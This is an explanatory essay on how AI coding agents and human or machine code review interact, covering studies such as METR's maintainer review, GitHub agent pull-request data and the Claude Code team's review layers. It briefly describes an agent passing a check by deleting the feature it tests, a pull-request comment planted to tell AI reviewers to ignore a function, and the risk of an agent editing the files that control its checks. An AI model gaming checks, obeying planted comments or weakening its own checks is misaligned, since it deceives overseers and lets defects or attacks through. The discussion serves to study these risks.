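A million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages nearly 670 lines per request. Engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so to review everything, each would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day. The team made human review optional and gradually handed almost all reviewing to agents. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, checks it, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they approve. It often merges the change itself.

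Progress was slow at first, because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers decided that telling it to try harder almost never helped. When the agent failed, they asked which tool, document or rule was missing, and had Codex add that to the codebase, where every later run would find it.

Sometimes the agents lacked a tool. When people couldn't test the application fast enough, the team let each agent start its own copy, click through it in a browser and read its logs. An engineer could then ask for a startup time under 800 milliseconds and leave the agent to measure it.

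Documents were harder to get right. The agent had no access to designs the team agreed on in chat until somebody added them to the codebase. The engineers first tried one big instruction file, but it took up context the agent needed for the task and quickly went out of date. They cut it to about 100 lines, mostly pointers to other documents. Automatic checks now look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searches for descriptions that no longer match the code.

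When a document wasn't enough, the team turned it into rules enforced by a linter, a program that checks code without running it. These rules limit which parts of the program may depend on which others and how long a file may be. The team put repair instructions in the linter's error messages, so the agent gets the correction as soon as it makes the mistake.

Codex copies patterns it finds in the codebase, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down a set of "golden principles", such as using one shared helper function instead of writing a new version each time. Background agents now regularly search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

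Few checks can block a merge, because Lopopolo thinks that when agents produce so much, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This makes sense for a test version used by colleagues, but a bug that makes a refund button pay twice would be expensive to correct, however fast the agents are.

People on the team still choose what to work on, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria, and check the results. By the end of the period, Codex could fix a bug and merge the fix from a single prompt, calling on a person only when the work required judgment. Lopopolo warns against expecting this elsewhere without a similar investment. The team didn't know whether the design of a program written entirely by agents would stay coherent over years, where human judgment helps most, or how better models would change the system. Lopopolo gives no defect rate or comparison with another team, and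 OpenAI has an interest in favorable results because it sells Codex.

### When a correction becomes a rule

Suppose the shop makes 40 changes a week, and one in 20 stores prices as decimal fractions. Correcting the two bad changes costs €10 of an engineer's time each week. If a check that rejects them costs €50 to build, it pays for itself in five weeks. It also catches bad changes that a tired engineer might miss.

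Like other recent work, *From Watching to Steering* (2026) recommends turning people's interventions into reusable skills for the agent. It draws on interviews with 12 experienced users. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) gives an example. A reviewer pointed out that a new internal connection was missing from the security policy's list of allowed connections. The comment became rule R17, which records where it came from, when it applies and why, and an item on the checklist that the agent goes through before it shows anyone its code.

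Writing the rule down is often not enough. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models would follow one developer's past corrections in later tasks. The models complied 32% of the time without the rules, 55% with the rules as text and 70% when a checker also compared their work with the rules. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then broke it. The test had only 29 items, but the result fits Tang and colleagues' finding about ignored instructions. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) cites a study in which instruction files made each task over 20% more expensive and generally didn't help agents complete more tasks, even though the agents followed them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) points out that repeating a rule that a linter already enforces is mostly waste.

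An agent can satisfy a check by deleting the feature that violates it. The shop's agent could pass the check against decimal fractions in refunds by removing the refund button, so the shop also needs a check that the button still works.

Rules can also outlast the problem they solved. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 agent failures over about six weeks in a personal collection of documents and scripts, and replayed five of them with and without their fixes. A current model finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old mistake didn't occur even without the fix. The fourth mistake, an outdated count in the documentation, came back whenever the check was missing. One person's files and three runs per condition are limited evidence, but removing a rule and running the old task again is an easy way to find out whether the rule is still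 needed.

Some corrections can't be turned into checks. Zhou and colleagues' system writes a small program to check a simple rule and asks a model to judge a less exact one, such as "explain the important tradeoffs". If the system can't build a reliable check, it keeps the rule as advice, and if the rule's meaning remains unclear, it leaves the rule out. "This is too complicated" is a typical example of a correction that is hard to check, because a limit on file length won't catch short but unnecessary code. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervene when an agent's approach is wrong or overcomplicated.

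Other corrections apply only once. In Anthropic's data, 5% of interruptions came from people changing the requirements mid-task. For example, the head of support might see the finished button and realise that customers who only want a different size will press it. The shop could then offer an exchange first, but nobody could have written that rule before seeing the button.

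## What human reviewers catch and miss

At many companies, an engineer still has to review an agent's pull requests. Programmers have reviewed each other's code for about fifty years, mainly to find bugs, but most of their comments have been about other things.

### Review before coding agents

Michael Fagan developed formal code inspections at IBM and described them in 1976. A small group with fixed roles read the code separately, then met to go through it and record the errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes modern review as much lighter, with a few colleagues reading a change when they have time and sending quick comments.

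The people Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft in 2013 expected review mainly to find defects, but it found fewer than they had hoped. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, summarizes the other benefits they got from review. It spread knowledge of the code through the team and kept people aware of their colleagues' work, and someone often suggested a different solution. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, found in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that far more comments dealt with keeping the code maintainable than with possible defects. On the refund button, reviewers would write "we already have a function that adds up an order" far more often than "this pays twice".

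Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research that found that the parts of a program where people had reviewed more of the changes needed fewer fixes after release. Teams that review everything are probably careful in other ways too, so review may not explain the whole difference.

### METR's test with project maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project and counts the agent's fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the projects would want the fixes that pass.

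METR recruited four active open-source maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which were which. They could accept a change or request corrections, and had to give their main reason. The usual automatic checks weren't available, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them not to hold missing tests against a change, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

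The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which their own projects had already merged. Most of the rejected changes were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way there. Still, one reviewer's verdict on one day is a noisy measurement.

METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction because the human-written changes always pass the tests. METR counts fixes that failed the tests as rejected. It checked this assumption on 27 bug reports and found only one where a valid fix had failed the tests.

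After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Before it, the gap was about 35 points. Those two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI-written changes | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

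Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have refused over 40% of the fixes that passed. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The gap would then be roughly 16 to 29 points, a wide range but well above zero.

The maintainers objected to fixes for three main reasons. Some fixes were badly written, for instance too long or against the project's conventions, some broke other code in the project, and some didn't solve the reported problem. The mix of objections varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more fixes that passed the tests but didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many fixes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on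 code quality than the Anthropic models.

The fixes that passed the tests but didn't work, according to the maintainers, matter most for reliability. In these cases a maintainer apparently noticed a bug that the tests had missed, though nobody checked whether the maintainers were right.

The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each. A human contributor would have received the comments and tried again, and METR warns against reading the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. It's unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose almost 10 points a year faster than acceptance, but when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. No repeat with 2026 models seems to be public. One would be useful, because better models and a good harness should fix the style problems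 that maintainers complained about.

The changes were also small. The human-written ones averaged about 17 lines, which is close to the best case for a human reader.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

METR paid the maintainers in its study to read agents' changes, but on GitHub, agents send changes to people who may not have time to review them. Researchers have studied the results using AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least about 100 GitHub stars. The agents studied are now at least a year old.

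In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of the pull requests in that subset received no review. AI reviewers alone handled most of the rest. By their counts, people took part in reviewing only 16% of all the agents' pull requests.

Duma and colleagues also compared agents and people within the same projects, and found that people reviewed agents' pull requests nearly as often as human-written ones, taking part in 30% and 31% of reviews respectively. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The researchers' category for the remaining comments includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), so not all of those were serious evaluation.

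Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 9,799 closed pull requests by coding agents, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Projects had merged 63% of them, ranging from 54% for Devin to 71% for both Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers then read 717 of the pull requests to find out why they were merged or rejected.

Of the 353 rejected changes they read, 36% had clearly failed, meaning that a test or automatic check had failed or a reviewer had written that the change didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for ordinary workflow reasons: somebody had already fixed the problem, a newer change had replaced this one, or the pull request had become inactive. If a colleague of the shop's engineer had already built a refund button, for example, the agent's version would count as a rejection however good it was. In the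 last third, somebody had closed the pull request without leaving a visible reason. Because rejections have such different causes, ranking agents by merge rate is unreliable. Devin had the lowest merge rate, but only 24% of its rejections were clear failures, against 48% for Codex.

In 79% of the merged changes, Peralta and colleagues found no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made a correction, which could mean that the code was fine or that nobody checked it. When reviewers did step in, they usually dealt with missing tests, the settings of automatic checks or local conventions, rather than whether the code worked.

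Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same person submitted and merged the change in 78% of merged agent pull requests and 58% of merged human ones. They see a risk that nobody independent checks the code. That concern is reasonable, but Farrag notes that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who works on the project. That developer may have read every line before submitting the code, and GitHub would not show that review.

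Even the number of comments can mislead. Yoshioka and colleagues report that each additional reviewer comment is associated with slightly better odds of a merge for human-written changes (up 2.7%) and slightly worse odds for agents' changes (down 2.8%). They interpret a long discussion of an agent's change as a sign of how much needs correcting. A long discussion of a colleague's change may mean that people are interested in it.

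Review effort is hard to predict when a pull request opens. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained simple models on information available at that point, such as the pull request's size and description. The models predicted very well whether the project would accept the change, but were poor at predicting how many comments it would get or how long it would take. The researchers suspect that these depend more on who has time to review. AI-written code seems to need slightly more discussion. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied a separate set of 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and counted 11.8% more rounds of comments when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed each other's.

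### How carefully people read AI-written code

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. While some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. They also said they rely less on test coverage and more on thinking through the critical cases themselves.

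Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code and randomly varied what they were told about the author. The engineers gave about the same ratings whether they read that the author had used AI or had not. But they rated identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so people who distrust AI might have reacted differently.

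*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision that was sometimes wrong. Their decisions did not clearly depend on whether they believed a person or an AI had written it.

One experiment did find some preference for human work. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, most of them master's students, to choose between two fixes for a security hole. AI models had written both fixes, and both had passed the tests. The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one of them. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that this was why.

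Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read code. The practitioners looked at code for up to 60% longer when they believed that AI had written it, but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure whether anyone found them.

The 385 participants did accept more wrong revisions when the surrounding code was complex. Yang and colleagues cite older research in which people also reviewed larger changes less effectively and made fewer useful comments on them. This is a problem for human review of agents' work, because an agent can produce a large change as easily as a small one. The OpenAI team that gave up writing code by hand had pull requests that averaged nearly 670 lines, about 40 times as long as the human-written changes in METR's study.

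It's less clear whether passing tests make reviewers careless. METR's maintainers knew that the changes had passed and rejected many of them anyway, but they were experts in their own projects and could earn a bonus for good reviews. By contrast, Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who thought a patch came from a machine looked less at the code and more at the tests. Such a reviewer will miss any misunderstanding that the agent has repeated in its own tests. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that shows people the same faulty code with and without a passing test result.

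Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Code review is a different task, but the incentives look similar, because approving a pull request takes one click, while rejecting it means working out what is wrong and explaining it.

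Comments from a machine reviewer can also steer people's attention. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. These developers found more of the minor problems than developers without such help, but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

Some people hardly review at all. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, a number of engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through. About half the participants review code every day, and all of them knew that researchers would look at their reviews, although those who left no comments may have seen the bugs and not reported them because nothing was at stake.

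The most useful number, the share of faults an ordinary engineer finds in an ordinary agent's pull request, still seems to be missing.

### The goals of review that people still serve

Human reviewers' clearest contribution is their knowledge of the project. Farrag studied 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had written documentation around one function, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used another, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The share of comments that drew on outside code is probably higher, because Farrag counted only those that mentioned the code by name. Zhong and colleagues found that people also ask what a change is for, request tests and explain conventions, whereas over 95% of AI reviewers' comments only suggest improvements or point out defects. Developers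 adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made, which suggests that many were useful.

People also still judge whether working code is good enough to keep. METR's maintainers rejected fixes that passed the tests but didn't meet the project's standards. However, they also rejected a third of the human-written changes. Other review judgments are also inconsistent. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), two people read 25 pull requests and judged whether each contained checks that fitted the change. Their agreement scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This inconsistency is another reason to turn standards into rules where possible.

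Human reviewers find bugs, but probably not the ones that matter most. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, and the other half came to light afterwards. This even split comes from how they built the collection and doesn't mean that reviewers catch half of all bugs. The best AI reviewer they tested found 64% of the bugs that people had missed, so many of these could have been caught in review. But it missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught, which is the best evidence that human review still adds some reliability.

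People did better than AI reviewers on bugs that affect maintainability and worse on severe bugs and those that make software unreliable. The way the researchers gathered the bugs may exaggerate this pattern. A bug that reviewers missed entered the collection only if somebody later reported it. Users report a button that submits a payment twice, but they can't tell that the code behind it is badly written. The collection therefore includes many of the severe bugs that reviewers missed but few of the maintainability problems they missed.

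It is doubtful that review still spreads knowledge. A colleague may benefit from a review comment for years, but a comment on an agent's code doesn't affect the agent's next run unless somebody adds it to the harness. Reviewers could still learn how the software works by reading the change, but not by skimming a summary and approving it. None of these studies measured what reviewers learned.

Finally, an approval records who let the change in. Reviewers seem to care about this. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice as many as for a human-written one. But an approval doesn't show that the reviewer understood the code. If the refund button pays twice, the person who approved the change may not be able to explain why, even if the shop knows who that is.

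## Replacing human review with machine review

Human reviewers are slow, miss many bugs and sometimes approve changes they have barely read. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, thinks companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents can now review changes instead.

### The argument against human review

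Monperrus argues that an agent can serve each of the purposes people give for code review at least as well as a person can. To find defects, an agent can read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function the change touches, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also write a fix, run the tests and close the review without waiting for anyone. Linters already enforce formatting, and an agent can extend this to things like consistent naming. It can check for known types of security hole more systematically than a developer doing a quick check. Colleagues also learn from reading each other's code, and Monperrus would replace this with explanations and updated documentation that an agent writes at each merge.

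Many companies let agents write code but still require a person to approve it, which Monperrus calls a dead end. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error. Checking them properly takes so much effort that reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. Agents also keep writing more code while people can't read any faster, so the queue grows and reviewers under time pressure read even less carefully.

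Monperrus finally weighs the time and delay of human review against the faults it catches. He cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10–15% of their working hours on review, and adds that a change often waits more than a day for a response. As agents improve, human reviewers catch fewer faults that the agents missed, but the time and delay stay the same. Monperrus believes that these already outweigh the benefit for routine changes, such as bug fixes, small features and updates to outside libraries.

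People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Monperrus also keeps human approval for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent can access. A person would probably still review the refund button because it pays out money, but not a new page footer.

### How well the argument holds up

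The paper contains no new experiment. Its most impressive figures come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, where agents went from solving under 2% of the tasks to over 70% in about two years. But fixing a reported bug is a different skill from noticing one in a finished change, and SWE-bench measures only the first. Monperrus's evidence on the quality of machine reviews comes largely from papers published in 2022 and 2023, which tested much weaker systems than today's. The paper is also careless in places. It calls agents' reviews "deterministic", although language models often give different answers to the same question. It also lists keeping a team aware of its code as a goal of review but never explains how agents would do that.

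Newer evidence supports Monperrus on finding defects. The best AI reviewer found roughly 720 of the 1,000 bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection, and human reviewers would have found another 100, though ordinary projects may have a different mix of bugs.

The evidence also supports the claim that human review doesn't scale. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of reviewers who saw more and more AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer comments on the code, and changes waited more than three times as long. *Agentic Code Review* reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As their teams used more AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31%, apparently without anyone deciding to drop those reviews.

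The claim that human review gives no real assurance is less clearly true. Reviewers may approve more changes because agents write better code. The maintainers in METR's study, who were paid to read carefully, rejected many AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, so Monperrus's criticism applies mainly to reviewers in a hurry. In the Faros data, incidents per pull request also more than tripled, which could mean that human review had stopped working or that teams needed more of it.

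Machine review can be expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of the company's Code Review tool at $15–25 per review, which would pay for a quarter of an hour of an engineer's time on the change. Some machine reviewers are cheaper but less thorough. Any machine reviewer can start immediately, whereas the median wait for a first human review at Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, was often several hours, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

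### Bugs that every reviewer misses

If a second run of the same model reviews the refund button, it will probably also count the 30 days from the order date and approve the code. Monperrus concedes that a model which tends to write a certain kind of security hole may also fail to notice it.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same bugs as the first. If the first reviewer catches 80 of the 100 bugs in a batch of changes, and the second is equally good but its misses are independent, the second catches 80% of the remaining 20, which brings the total to 96. If both reviewers are instead runs of one model that never detects 15 of the bugs, each run still catches 80, but it misses the same 15 every time and 5 others by chance. The second run then finds most of the 5 that the first missed by chance and none of the 15.

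| Reviewers | Bugs caught, independent misses | Bugs caught, 15 bugs invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 96 | about 85 |
| 5 | nearly 100 | 85 |

A worse reviewer can therefore be more useful as an addition than another copy of a good one. A different model that caught only 60 of the 100 bugs, but whose misses were independent of the first model's, would raise the total caught to 92.

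Machine review probably misses more bugs when the same model writes and reviews the code. An agent usually tests and corrects its code before submitting it, so the bugs that remain are ones it overlooked. A reviewer with the same weaknesses will catch a smaller share of these than of bugs in general.

Claude reviews most of the code in the blogger paddo's projects, then a different company's model reviews it again, and Claude checks whether the second model's findings are real. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) gives rough figures for 51 of these second reviews, matched to changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one real bug, and in 29 it found a serious one. Two models separately noticed that a payment timeout could make the program count a refund twice. About a quarter of the second models' findings were false alarms.

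These figures exaggerate the value of a second company's model. As paddo points out, Claude's reviews used only medium effort, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and 12 of the 29 serious cases came from a single pull request. A second Claude review might also have found some of the bugs, but there was no comparison with one. There could also be an error in the opposite direction, because Claude decided which findings were real and may have dismissed real bugs that it could not see.

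paddo's other tests show more directly that models repeat themselves. When Claude Opus wrote the same change four times, it failed the same two tests each time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This is about writing code rather than reviewing it, but a misunderstanding that persists over four attempts would probably persist in a review. On another change, every model from every company failed, so even a mixed group of reviewers shares some blind spots.

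Human and machine reviewers don't miss bugs fully independently of each other either, because some bugs are hard to see. Yang and colleagues' AI reviewer missed 36% of the bugs that people had missed and about 20% of the bugs they had caught. If its misses had been independent of theirs, the two rates would have been about the same.

Monperrus proposes using several reviewers, preferably based on different models, and merging a change only if they all agree. This catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. If each of five independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, 41% of good changes will draw at least one objection. Someone or something then has to decide which objections are valid. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) describes a newsletter writer who handles this by having a second family of models review the code and requiring evidence for every finding. Bronsdon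 has stopped reading code and thinks others should too, except where a failure could threaten lives or critical infrastructure.

### When a machine reviewer should not have approved

A person who doesn't understand a change will usually say so, whereas a model may just approve it. Monperrus wants developers to train reviewers to answer "I don't know" and to give confidence estimates that match their record, so that about 95% of the changes approved with 95% confidence turn out to be fine. People would then look at the uncertain ones. This could work, but it is difficult to check. A company learns that an approval was wrong only if someone finds the bug, so a reviewer that confidently approves changes with unnoticed bugs will seem well calibrated.

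An attacker can also manipulate a machine reviewer, for example by submitting a pull request with a code comment that tells any AI reading it to ignore the next function. A person might believe a false comment but wouldn't take it as an order. Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence and that companies have to treat this as a serious threat. Monperrus also hopes machine review will relieve overworked open-source maintainers, but the lack of a complete defence weakens the case for using it there, because open-source projects accept changes from strangers. Using several models helps only if the same text doesn't fool them all. A rule outside the model's control that requires a person to approve certain changes gives firmer protection. Anthropic tells companies to set up such a rule when they use its review tools.

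A reviewer also can't check code against a requirement it has never seen. The blog post *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* makes this the main point of its reply to Monperrus. Its author runs a very similar pipeline, in which three agents check correctness, conventions and security, and an independent model then looks for faults. The post agrees that people should stop searching changes for bugs, but objects that Monperrus treats human judgment as a rare exception, when somebody has to decide what "correct" means for every change that matters.

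The post's example is not very persuasive. An AI reviewer found a misattributed statistic in a draft article, and a person had to decide what the sentence should say, though a model could probably have looked up the source. The refund period is a better example because the answer depends on what the shop chooses to offer. But it shows only that a person has to specify the rule, not that a person has to read the code. An engineer who didn't know about the 30 days would also miss the mistake. Monperrus also expects developers to spend more time specifying requirements, so the two sides agree more than their titles suggest.

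Monperrus's escalation rule still has a weakness. An agent can ask for help when a requirement is unclear, but it can't flag a requirement it doesn't suspect exists. The shop could reduce the risk by giving the reviewer the specification and asking the head of support to check a one-line summary of what the button does.

Critics of machine review also worry about architecture, the overall design of a program. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews should protect it, since human code reviewers comment mostly on surface matters. That is reasonable for large decisions, but a design can also decay through hundreds of small changes that would never reach an architecture review. Regular clean-up by agents, as done by the OpenAI team that gave up hand-written code, may address this decay better than either kind of review.

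### The Claude Code team's review process

Anthropic's Claude Code team has put much of what Monperrus recommends into practice. Wang et al. (2026) say in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Elsewhere at Anthropic, changes to the company's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, far too many for people to read line by line.

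The team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more incidents or reverts (removals of merged changes). Most pull requests should need at most one person, who can be the author. To track human time, the team counts approvals and comments by people and measures how long changes wait for a person to respond. If reverts or incidents increase, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

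A change goes through these layers:

| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests and other automatic checks; a second agent reviews the change without the first one's conversation |
| Required checks | Tests run again on several operating systems; any failure blocks the merge |
| Code review | Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding; open findings block the merge |
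| Security review | A separate check, which can also block the merge |
| Human approval | A program estimates the risk and requires zero, one or two people |
| Merge queue | The checks run once more on the newest version of the code |
| Release | Anthropic's employees use the new version first, then some users, then everyone |
| After release | The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble and can switch the feature off or undo the change |

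The votes deal with false alarms, which would otherwise pile up as the number of reviewers grows. But the bug hunters and the voters all appear to be Claude, which is paddo's main criticism. If Claude can't detect a bug, more Claude reviewers won't help, and if one does find it, the others might vote it down. The later layers partly make up for this, because a test's result doesn't depend on which model wrote the code, and employees who use the new version will notice some bugs that no reviewer could.

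According to paddo, the team turns every incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if its score goes up. These scores are a better reason to trust the reviewer than comments that sound sensible, though they give little evidence of how it will handle kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

Some of the team's problems came from letting agents react to each other. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team then told the reviewer to stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and that the team acknowledges it still lacks a control.

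People always have to approve changes to billing, to the program that updates Claude Code on users' computers, and to the files that control the automatic checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Requiring human approval for the files that control the checks is sensible, because an agent that could freely edit them could weaken the checks. More generally, Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends that experts review legal risks and security-sensitive code, and that product managers and designers judge whether a feature is good. It predicts that this list will change with the next model.

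Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, going from 50 reverts in 1,000 changes to 60 in 2,000 would lower the share by 40%. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the review process. The models may have improved over the summer, and agents may have split the same work into smaller changes, each less likely to fail. The team also sometimes repairs a bad change with a new one, which wouldn't count as a revert.

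A similar result from Intercom, which makes customer-service software, is even harder to interpret. According to the design firm ZURB, changes approved by AI at Intercom ship five times faster than those approved by people, and the company reverts fewer of the AI-approved changes. But Intercom uses a risk score to assign changes to AI or human reviewers. If the AI gets the safer changes, fewer of them would probably be reverted even if it reviewed no better than people do.

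Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the method. In November, five weeks after the team's account, the company launched Claude Ship, which reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those the customer's policy allows (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). It is still in beta (Pogorelec, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). Osmani (2026) says in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent has often fixed the problem a reviewer found before the author gets back. With Claude Ship, one company's model can write, review, correct and approve a change, and the customer's policy determines how much human judgment remains.

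### Who still understands the code

If people stop reading changes, they also stop learning how the program works. Nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code, and the team doesn't think anyone needs one, because Claude can explain any part of the code on request.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, which lets them explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and where a new feature would fit. He gave the example of a team that took over another team's compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. The new team had full documentation and could ask the original programmers for advice. The original programmers still saw immediately that the new team's proposed additions worked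 around the design instead of using it. Naur concluded that documents can't fully convey the theory, and that a program dies when the team that has the theory breaks up, even if it still runs.

Suppose a shop's refund button blocks any refund over €500 because the bank once froze the shop's account after a series of large automatic payments. An agent can read the limit in the code, but if nobody wrote down the reason, it may well invent a plausible one. When the shop asks it to raise the limit to €1,000, it will find no reason to object, but a programmer who remembers the frozen account would.

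But Naur was writing about documents, which can't answer questions. An agent can search years of old changes, emails and complaints for the frozen account, and unlike an employee, it doesn't leave for another job. Large programs were too big for any one person to know completely long before agents existed, and teams managed because different people knew different parts. The real loss comes when there are parts nobody knows, and the team's statement about a *complete* model doesn't address that.

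claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, makes a more practical objection. If Claude writes the code and also explains it, the team needs some way to notice when an explanation is confidently wrong. Running the program will expose a false explanation of what the code does, but not of why somebody wanted it that way.

Monperrus admits that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people pass on what they know, and suggests mentoring and pair programming, in which two people write code together. Pair programming is an odd remedy for a team whose agents write the code. People may do better to explain each important part of the program to a colleague now and then, and check with an agent only afterwards. Whether that is worth their time depends on how hard it becomes to change a program that agents have written and reviewed for several years. The Claude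 Code team's published figures cover one summer, which is too short to show this.

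## Feedback from users and from running software

Suppose the refund button passes every test and review, and a month after its release the shop is paying out twice as many refunds. The code meets the specification, but customers have noticed that refunds are easy now, so they order a shirt in three sizes and return two. No reviewer could have found this in the code, and the head of support could not have put it in the specification, because customers only started doing it once they had the button.

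### Why software has to keep changing

In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman (1996) treats this as normal for any program that does a job in the real world. In 1968 he began studying how IBM made software, and he formulated eight laws over the following decades. Under the first, a program that people use "must be continually adapted else it becomes progressively less satisfactory".

One reason is that installing and using a program changes the conditions its programmers assumed, as with the three shirts. The world also changes for other reasons. Every program contains many assumptions, some of which nobody wrote down, and more of them become false each year. Nobody knows which ones until the program behaves oddly. Users also grow irritated at having to do by hand what the programmers left out to save time or money. Other laws hold that a program grows more complex unless somebody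 works to simplify it, and that users will think its quality is declining unless somebody maintains it, partly because they come to expect more.

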